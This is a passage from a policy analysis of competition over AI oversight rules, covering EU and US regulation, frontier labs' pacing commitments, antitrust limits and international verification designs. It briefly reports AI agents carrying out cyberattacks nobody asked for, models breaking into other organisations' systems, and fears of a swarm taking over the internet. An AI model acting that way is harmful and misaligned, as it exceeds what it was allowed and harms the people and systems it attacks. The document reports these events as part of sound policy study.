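The missing standards and authorities would have been a problem even if no other country had an AI industry. They are enough to explain a delay, but not the whole package. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* says the machinery exemption followed lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Germany exports a lot of machinery, so foreign competition may have mattered more for that exemption. But the German government may also have been responding to a large domestic industry that wanted less paperwork regardless of foreign competition.

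The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies if they sell AI systems in the EU. A German supplier of hiring software therefore faces the same rules as an American one when both sell to a French employer. The American firm may still have an advantage if it can first earn money and improve its product under looser rules at home. Anyone who says that competition forced the delay should show that this advantage is large.

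The EU has not published such evidence. In The Parliament Magazine's *Ireland's digital moment*, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the changes complains that lawmakers worked without an impact assessment. The member also says that such fast-track laws can erode protections when lobbying is heavy. A useful assessment would have compared firms' plans to relocate or withhold products under the high-risk duties with their plans in the absence of those duties.

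Late 2027 will be a better test of the practical explanation, which will look much weaker if the standards and authorities are ready and the EU postpones the duties again. The EU also plans a broader review of its digital rules, a "digital fitness check", for early 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre.

Foreign governments can also apply pressure directly. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules. Such a threat could weaken a rule even if no firm were able to relocate, and the remedy would be trade negotiation rather than lower compliance costs.

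### Automated decisions in the EU and Britain

The Commission used the same competitiveness argument for changing Article 22 of the GDPR, with less success so far. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, objected that the plan would move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) interpreted the plan the same way.

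Member states resisted the change to Article 22, and their first compromise text appeared to remove it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They announced an agreed position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The three institutions cannot begin negotiating a final text until Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). In the meantime, the old Article 22 remains in force.

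Businesses disagreed about how fast to go. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv accused the Council of retreating from simplification. But AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Germany and seven other countries had a planned agreement postponed in June, and that more than 30 industry associations had campaigned for extra time. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the shift of many of the remaining reforms into explanatory passages and regulators' guidance, which do not bind firms in the way the law does.

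Article 22 stayed in place even though the AI Act's deadline was postponed, which suggests that strict rules can withstand foreign competition. Article 22 may have lasted because it already applies and has regulators and campaigners to defend it, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties had not started.

Britain did loosen its version of the rules on automated decisions. Firms used to need a narrow exception to make a significant decision entirely by machine. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets them make most such decisions this way, as long as they tell the person affected and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. It is now up to that person to object. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

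Competition with other countries does not explain the details of the Act well, although the British government presented it as a way to promote growth. In 2021 a government taskforce proposed abolishing Article 22 entirely, but ministers dropped the idea after most respondents to a consultation opposed it. Ministers also had a reason to stay close to EU law, because the EU allows personal data to flow freely to Britain only while it considers British protections essentially equivalent to its own. It renewed that approval in December 2025. The British case therefore shows the Brussels effect limiting how far a country loosens its rules, even one that left the EU partly to write its own.

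Researchers could test whether the change attracted business by comparing how many lenders and recruiters automate decisions in Britain and Ireland before and after it. If automation rises in Britain while jobs and investment stay where they were, the law will have changed how British firms treat people without attracting firms from abroad.

### California, Colorado and Washington

California has tightened its rules, though less than it first planned. In September 2025, its privacy agency finished regulations on technology that replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Businesses that use it have until January 2027 to start telling people about it and, in many cases, letting them opt out. The rules do not apply if a person involved in the decision understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the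 decision.

Earlier drafts also covered software that only helped a person decide. The agency dropped that part in 2025 after objections from businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom. The change cut the agency's estimate of first-year costs to business from $834 million to $143 million, according to the news site CalMatters.

A company can move its offices, or threaten to, to punish a state for a law, even if the same rules would still apply to its customers. California, for example, has many technology jobs to lose. The threat is believable only if the company would bear the expense of leaving its staff and suppliers behind, and past moves by firms that opposed a law would be better evidence of this than letters to the governor.

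Colorado went further than California and then retreated. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, which required firms to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and, where feasible, to let people appeal to a human. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on the industry and asked Congress for a national rule instead. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care but keeps notices, explanations and the option of human review.

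Colorado's original law never took effect, so the state could not have seen firms leave over the cost of complying. Firms had only said that the cost would be too high. They may have been right, but a state that weakens a law before it takes effect cannot find out whether they were.

The federal government was also pressing Colorado to change course. In a December 2025 executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, President Trump singled out Colorado's for criticism. The order set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot override a state law without a court or Congress, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Even so, the lawsuits and funding threats give states a reason to weaken their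 rules that is unrelated to losing firms to their neighbours.

A single national rule could end competition between the states, but its effect on oversight would depend on how strict it was. If the federal government removed state laws without replacing them, every state would be as lenient as the most lenient one.

### Utah offers permission

Utah has tried to attract AI companies through agreements that suspend some state rules while a company tests a product under supervision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

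The pilot reduces human oversight in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

So far, Utah has not weakened any other state's protections. A doctor or company generally needs permission from the state where the patient is, so a patient in California gains no right to an AI prescription. But Utah is competing for companies, and Nolla might not have launched this service in a state that required a doctor. California would face pressure later if companies pointed to Utah and asked for the same treatment.

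It would be a race to the bottom if California copied Utah's permission because companies threatened to leave, without looking at the results. California would learn something useful if Utah published its error rates and California waited for enough cases. Stages that end after a set number of patients may miss rare harms. If the system made one dangerous choice per 500 patients on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 500.

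### Rules that spread

Strict rules can also spread. California limited the use of AI in health coverage decisions in 2024, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on the subject in 2025. Some of these states usually favour light regulation, so it is unlikely that they simply followed California's politics. The states also had little reason to fear that insurers would move away, because these laws apply based on the patient's location rather than the insurer's.

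South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one. South Korea kept to its starting date when the EU was preparing to postpone, but allowed a grace period of at least a year before fines.

Brazil copied the GDPR's protection against automated decisions but left out the right to human review. Its data protection law lets people ask a firm to review a decision made entirely by machine. In 2019 Congress tried to require a human reviewer, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement, arguing that it would make many firms' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. A firm in Brazil can therefore use one machine to review another's decision. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the part of a rule that takes staff time on every case is the least likely to spread.

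### Critics of the race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that governments which describe AI as a race may cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder, even if nobody was racing to begin with. In terms of the two-insurer game, each government would assume that delegation is its rival's dominant strategy without checking the payoffs. If the game was really one of coordination, that belief alone could produce the bad outcome.

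Bradford's *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) also disputes that Europe must choose between the two. It attributes Europe's lag in innovation to a fragmented market and scarce capital, as Draghi does, and to harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Repealing an oversight rule would fix none of these. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* goes further and argues that firms invest more readily where laws are clear and dependable. This is a fair objection to moving a law's deadline days before it applies, but it does not justify rules that were unclear from the start.

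Competition between countries can be real despite these criticisms. The tax research found it where capital could move, and a government might reasonably fear losing the companies that train the most capable models. But the critics give a reason to ask whether a particular rule justifies that fear. American politicians often say China will win if the United States regulates, yet China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, and its 2021 privacy law lets people refuse significant decisions made solely by machine. The United States has no general federal right of that kind.

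## Can AI companies restrain themselves together?

Frontier AI companies are a useful test of collective restraint because there are only a handful of them and their leaders openly say that competition stops them from slowing down alone. If they cannot hold back together, thousands of insurers or retailers are unlikely to manage it without a law.

These companies also delegate part of their research to AI, as when an agent picks the next experiment, runs it and builds on the result without a researcher judging that step. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) writes that this is starting to happen across the industry and is the main reason progress has sped up since about the summer. Human review slows this research, and the delays add up. If a round of research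 takes ten days and review adds two, after 60 days a company without review has finished six rounds and a company with it has finished five, and each round may make the next one faster.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development, and it covers more than delegation. A company could delay a large training run while giving its agents as much freedom as before. It could also require human approval for every experiment and make up the lost speed with more computing power, which would increase oversight without slowing progress.

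### From a staff statement to a White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research could push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

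John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate. Such knowledge can be enough for companies to cooperate in a coordination game like the one described earlier, but it doesn't change what they would do in a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Besides the faster progress, he cited the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of alignment work would now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

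1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

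Rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced agreement the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). Within days, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). But a company can publicly agree that progress should be slower without committing to a particular speed.

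President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee these checks. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

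The accord creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers limits the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text allows for later laws, and Amodei called it only "a start".

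Two companies then gave outside evaluators access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

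Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors are backed by a state that can fine or close a bank, while METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. The redactions, even if narrow, are also a problem because a rival cannot tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or a broken promise.

### A six-week delay

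On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

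Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This limits delegation directly because it delays using the newest model to build the next one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect can be this small because a rival may build the same capability during the delay. In an invented example, Anthropic would build a dangerous capability on day 100 and a rival would build it on day 110. If only Anthropic waits six weeks, it gets there on day 142, but the rival still gets there on day 110, so the capability arrives just ten days later. If the rival would have been first anyway, Anthropic's delay postpones nothing. If both companies wait, the capability arrives the full 42 days later. Anthropic's smaller experiments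 also continue during the delay, so it loses less than six weeks of progress.

The delay therefore does little to slow the field, but it could make Anthropic's next model safer whatever its rivals do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. That move may slow the company more than the delay will because, unlike the delay, it does not end in January.

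Amodei believes that one company's good practice also encourages others to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, restraint helps a company attract better staff, and its rivals may copy that restraint without any agreement.

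This probably works better for publishing safety tests than for slowing down, since many researchers want to work on the most advanced models. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers the leading safety practices still "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that the improvements justify speeding up the field.

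### When cooperation holds

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out when competing AI companies can be expected to cooperate on safety. All three were at OpenAI at the time. They give a company four possible payoffs: *a* if both it and its rival restrain themselves, *b* if it does so alone, *c* if it races while the rival holds back, and *d* if both race. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint, it should restrain itself when

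p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 10, *b* is 2, *c* is 9 and *d* is 4. The company should then restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If evaluators would quickly expose a company that raced in secret, *c* might fall to 7, and a probability above 40% would be enough. But if racing alone could win the whole market, *c* might rise to 11. The companies would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough.

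Each of the five terms gives one condition that makes cooperation easier. The events of 2026 bear on all of them.

| Condition | What helped in 2026 | What hurt |
|---|---|---|
| High trust (*p* is high) | Rivals backed Amodei in public, and two companies let evaluators in | Companies can redact what the evaluators report |
| Shared upside (*a* is high) | Amodei expects extra time to reduce the risk greatly | Nobody knows how much safety a slower pace would buy |
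| Low exposure (*b* is not too bad) | A six-week delay is short enough to recover from | Leading US companies are only months apart |
| Low advantage (*c* is low) | A company caught racing might face tougher rules | AI that speeds up research can turn a small lead into a large one |
| Shared downside (*d* is low) | The Hugging Face incident alarmed rivals as well as OpenAI | A company may expect to win before anything goes badly wrong |

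Trust also suffered on the day of the accord. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems.

Keeping the advantage of racing alone small looks like the hardest condition to meet. Askell and colleagues argue that closely matched companies find it harder to cooperate, because each gains more by not cooperating. Yet customers and competition authorities normally want close competition. In March, the White House economic official Ryan Baasch said the United States was "blessed" to have at least five frontier laboratories whose models overtake one another every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

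Companies also need to know what counts as breaking a promise. Outsiders who can see the computers can check a promise to start no large training run before January, but they can hardly check a promise to take "adequate time" over safety, which is how Amodei's first essay defines pacing. Askell and colleagues warn that without a clear line, companies may not know when to respond to a rival's behaviour.

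Askell and colleagues compare two industries' attempts to police themselves. US nuclear power companies set up a body that inspects plants and spreads good practice, and chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. The White House accord is closer to the chemical programme, since a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

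Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would supply one. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing frontier development. Amodei adds, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes and supports, that states should mostly stay free to pass stricter rules and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

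### When one company refuses a customer

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested whether a rival takes the business that one company turns down. In 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic would not let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He said today's AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule them out for the future and offered to help the department with research on improving reliability.

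The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could let an enemy sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks.

OpenAI said it had kept limits on both surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its published wording on weapons was looser than Anthropic's. It barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the limit depends on rules the government writes. OpenAI replied that the contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at signing, and that its own staff and technical safeguards give further protection.

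A competitor took the business in less than a day, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter asking their companies to keep the same two limits. They argued that the department was using each company's fear that another would give in, and that this would work only if the companies did not know each other's positions.

Anthropic also gained from refusing. Its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend, so some customers evidently approved. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Few firms will face a customer this powerful. A hospital that dislikes a supplier's terms, for example, can buy elsewhere but cannot order other organisations to stop dealing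 with that supplier.

Competitors can also catch up with a company that withholds a product. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns about its ability to find security flaws. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### The antitrust obstacle

US law lets a company slow down on its own but may forbid it from agreeing with its rivals to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. In a comment to the competition agencies, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, lists restricting output and suppressing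 innovation among the relevant harms. An agreement to improve products more slowly comes close to doing both, whereas sharing the results of safety tests does neither.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the claim that competition itself is harmful cannot justify an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic had raised.

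Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that slower improvement reduces what subscribers get for their money, and they want three times their losses and a court order to stop. They do not claim the companies' safety concerns are fake, or object to any company slowing down by itself.

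As Stan explains, the plaintiffs built the case almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They cite Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. The public commitments that help rivals trust one another can therefore also help plaintiffs prove an agreement. Even a weak case may lead lawyers to advise companies against further meetings.

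Governments could reduce this problem in several ways:

- The competition agencies could issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as an article in Lawfare proposes. They could do this without Congress, but guidance would not bind courts or stop private lawsuits.
- Congress could create a safe harbour, a legal protection for listed activities such as sharing test results or reports of incidents.
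- Officials could mediate talks on pace and grant the narrow waiver that Amodei wants.
- Congress could set the limit itself. Companies would then be obeying a law and would not need to agree on anything.

Setting the limit by law is the most reliable of these because it also binds a company that would have refused to join. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation. But Congress would have to act, and much of it is hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

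The companies may need less than that. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) sets out one view, that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion. Anthropic needed no exemption to invite METR in or to delay its own training run. It would need an exemption or a law mainly to agree on a speed limit with other companies, which is also the measure with the best chance of gaining more than a few days.

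### Whether the leaders would gain from the rules

"Moat-digging" is the suspicion that large companies want safety rules to keep smaller ones out. Economists call the broader problem regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. In *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, Chen (2026) argues that the largest laboratories have presented themselves as the natural choice to write AI safety rules, and that they can absorb compliance costs that would hurt smaller competitors. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it on the rules, while one with $50 million spends 20%.

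The usual reply is to exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the rules Amodei proposes would require little of a start-up that builds ordinary software on someone else's model, because they concern the most advanced systems.

Even with an exemption, some companies would keep an advantage. If a speed limit let every company improve its models by the same amount each quarter, today's leader would stay in front. A fairer limit would hold back only the companies at the frontier and let the others catch up. But the leaders would then be even closer together and each would have more to gain by cheating, so the limit would need stronger enforcement.

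In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that even a sincere leader in that position should not decide how fast everyone may go. Amodei's motives would matter less if a public body set the limit. His November proposals for legislation go some way towards that, but under the accord the companies still police themselves.

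Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence about its motives. It accepted evaluators and delayed its training before any law required it to, which suggests it is not seeking a monopoly. But both steps also improve its reputation shortly before a share sale, and neither made it lose its lead. Outsiders could better judge whether it seeks a monopoly by reading the rules and seeing whom they burden, but the rules are not always public. In August the White House and the largest companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that officials did not publish it and that smaller laboratories were unhappy.

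## International agreements and how they could be enforced

An American limit on the pace of AI development would leave Chinese companies free to move faster, which is why Amodei's plan ends with democratic governments trying to coordinate with China. Insurers are easier to govern without a treaty, because a country can apply its oversight rules to any insurer that serves customers there. International agreement matters more where harm crosses borders, as it could with a dangerous frontier model, or where a firm can escape a law by moving.

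Governments that make such an agreement face the same temptation as the two insurers. Each may gain by letting its own firms break the rules while other countries' firms keep them. The governments therefore need verification, meaning checks that each is keeping its promises, and a penalty for any that is not.

### How large a penalty has to be

A party that weighs only gains and losses will keep its promise if

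probability of detection × penalty > gain from defecting.

In the five-firm layoff model, a firm gained 0.039 of a wage per task by breaking a promise to limit automation. If inspectors detect one breach in five, the penalty must exceed 0.039 / 0.2 = 0.195 of a wage per task to make a breach unprofitable. For a firm with 1,000 tasks that each cost $50,000 a year in wages, the gain is $1.95 million and the penalty must exceed $9.75 million.

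As detection weakens, the penalty needed to deter breaches quickly becomes unrealistic. If inspectors detect one breach in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 3.9 wages per task, or $195 million, nearly four times what the firm paid in wages before it automated anything. The firm might go bankrupt before paying it, and few governments would impose such a fine. If the parties are willing to impose at most 0.1 of a wage per task, they have to detect more than 39% of breaches.

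False alarms make enforcement harder. Suppose inspectors catch 20% of cheats but also wrongly punish 10% of honest firms. Cheating then raises a firm's chance of punishment by ten percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 0.39 to deter it. An honest firm has a one-in-ten chance of paying that penalty, so it loses at least 0.039 on average. Each firm gained only 0.039 from joint restraint in the model, so an honest firm would have no reason to join. With these payoffs, an agreement is worth joining only if inspectors catch cheats more than twice as often as they punish honest firms, or if the members get the fines back.

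Good records make breaches much easier to deter. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of being inspected each year, and inspectors can find old breaches in its files. They then have a 67% chance of finding a breach within five years, and the penalty needs to exceed only 0.058 to deter it. Making firms keep their records for five years would deter them as much as tripling the penalty would, provided they take a fine in five years as seriously as one today.

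Arms control shows what happens when detection or punishment is missing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its founding members, ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors confirm that the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. It ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. The main American remedy for the alleged breach was to leave the treaty.

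### Five designs

The designs below differ in what governments promise and who would bear the consequences of a breach. Only one of them, the Council of Europe's convention, is an existing AI treaty.

| Design | Who joins | What they promise | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Any state | To regulate civilian AI to an international standard | An international body | Lost trade in AI products and chips |
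| Club | States willing to adopt a common rule | To enforce the rule at home | The other members | A tariff on exports to members |
| Minimum standard | Ideally all large economies | To charge firms for using laxer rules abroad | National authorities | Other governments take what the firm saved |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states | To protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is in use | National bodies and a conference of the parties | No set penalty |
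| Limit on computing power | The United States, China and others | Not to train AI beyond a set scale | Inspectors who track chips | Countermeasures by other members |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual firms. The organisation would inspect national regulators, which would in turn inspect the firms. Certified countries could then refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling AI chips to those countries.

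Aviation already works somewhat like this. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator concluded that Mexico's safety oversight fell short of international standards, so Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023. The restriction gave the airlines a strong reason to press their government for better oversight.

Certification needs far fewer international inspectors than checking every firm would. But a country can have good rules and enforce them badly, as New York City did with its hiring law. International inspectors could repeat a sample of each country's inspections, much as state auditors did with the city's. The import ban would be harder to apply. A customs officer cannot tell whether AI scheduled production at the factory that made a shirt, so the ban would work best for AI services and the chips.

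The economist William Nordhaus proposed the club for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from outsiders, so customs officers would not need to measure the carbon in each product. In Nordhaus's model, countries do not sustain deep cuts in emissions without a penalty, but even small tariffs can hold a large club together. Members would collect the tariff revenue, which would give them a reason to impose the penalty.

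Whether such a club could work for AI oversight depends heavily on its members' share of world trade. Suppose a country gains $1 billion a year by having no oversight rules. If it exports $100 billion to the club and bears the full cost of a 2% tariff, staying out costs it $2 billion, so it joins. If it exports only $20 billion, the tariff costs it $400 million, so it stays out. A club therefore has to start with large markets, and the largest outsiders could still retaliate with tariffs. The club's tariff would also conflict with world trade rules against discriminating between countries, and Nordhaus thinks governments would have to amend those rules.

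Everyone can see which countries refuse to join a club, but a member that neglects enforcement is much harder to detect. Tariffs could therefore lead many countries to join without enforcing the rules.

The third design would copy the 15% minimum corporate tax that more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021. It covers multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a tax haven charges such a company 5%, the country where the parent company is based can collect the other ten percentage points. If it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The haven gives up revenue without saving the company any money, so it may as well charge 15% itself, even if nobody punishes it for charging less.

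A similar rule could remove the gain from moving AI decisions abroad. If a two-minute human check costs $2 per claim and an insurer avoids it by processing claims in a country that does not require one, its home government could charge it $2 per claim. This would be harder to enforce than a minimum tax, because a firm can record a human check that never took place, while tax authorities can see tax payments in a company's accounts. A powerful country can also weaken such a system. After Congress considered retaliatory taxes in 2025, the countries in the tax deal agreed in January 2026 to exempt American multinationals from its two main top-up rules.

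The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. Countries that ratify it must make sure people can challenge AI decisions that significantly affect their human rights. For private companies, each government may choose between applying the convention's duties directly and taking other measures. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments report to one another on what they have done, but the convention sets no fine or trade penalty for doing too little. It could still matter in countries whose courts take treaties into account, or where campaigners can use it to press for a better law.

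The strictest design comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban dangerous research and any training run above 10²⁴ operations, while people could keep using current, safe applications. That limit is well below what recent frontier models have needed, so the agreement would halt frontier development instead of pacing it. It would also require monitoring of any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even 16 such chips, running at about 40% of their peak speed, could reach the training limit in five years, and 1,000 could reach it in a month.

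A fixed limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year, after three years developers can build a model within the limit that would once have needed eight times the limit. This is one reason to restrict research too, but a treaty body would find a new training method much harder to detect than a data centre. The limit also wouldn't stop an insurer from delegating every claims decision to an existing model.

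### Counting chips and checking judgement

Governments can check whether a limit on computing power is being followed because training frontier AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Few factories can make these chips, and the data centres that hold them use enormous amounts of electricity. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect banned training or secret data centres. Some, such as studying satellite images, energy use and customs records, need no permission from the suspected country. Others require the country to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The rest depend on special hardware, such as chips that report their location.

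Inspectors also need to know what a data centre's owner is doing with the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and an inspector could rerun parts of it to check that the recorded training produces the snapshots. Inspectors could check a small sample of chips. If a banned run uses one chip in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one chip from that run.

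No comparable test exists for human oversight. Whether a person really judged a decision depends on that person's knowledge, workload and freedom to disagree. A data centre that runs an insurer's claims system looks the same whether or not a handler reads the files. Inspectors have to rely on indirect evidence, and a firm that knows what they will look for can fake much of it.

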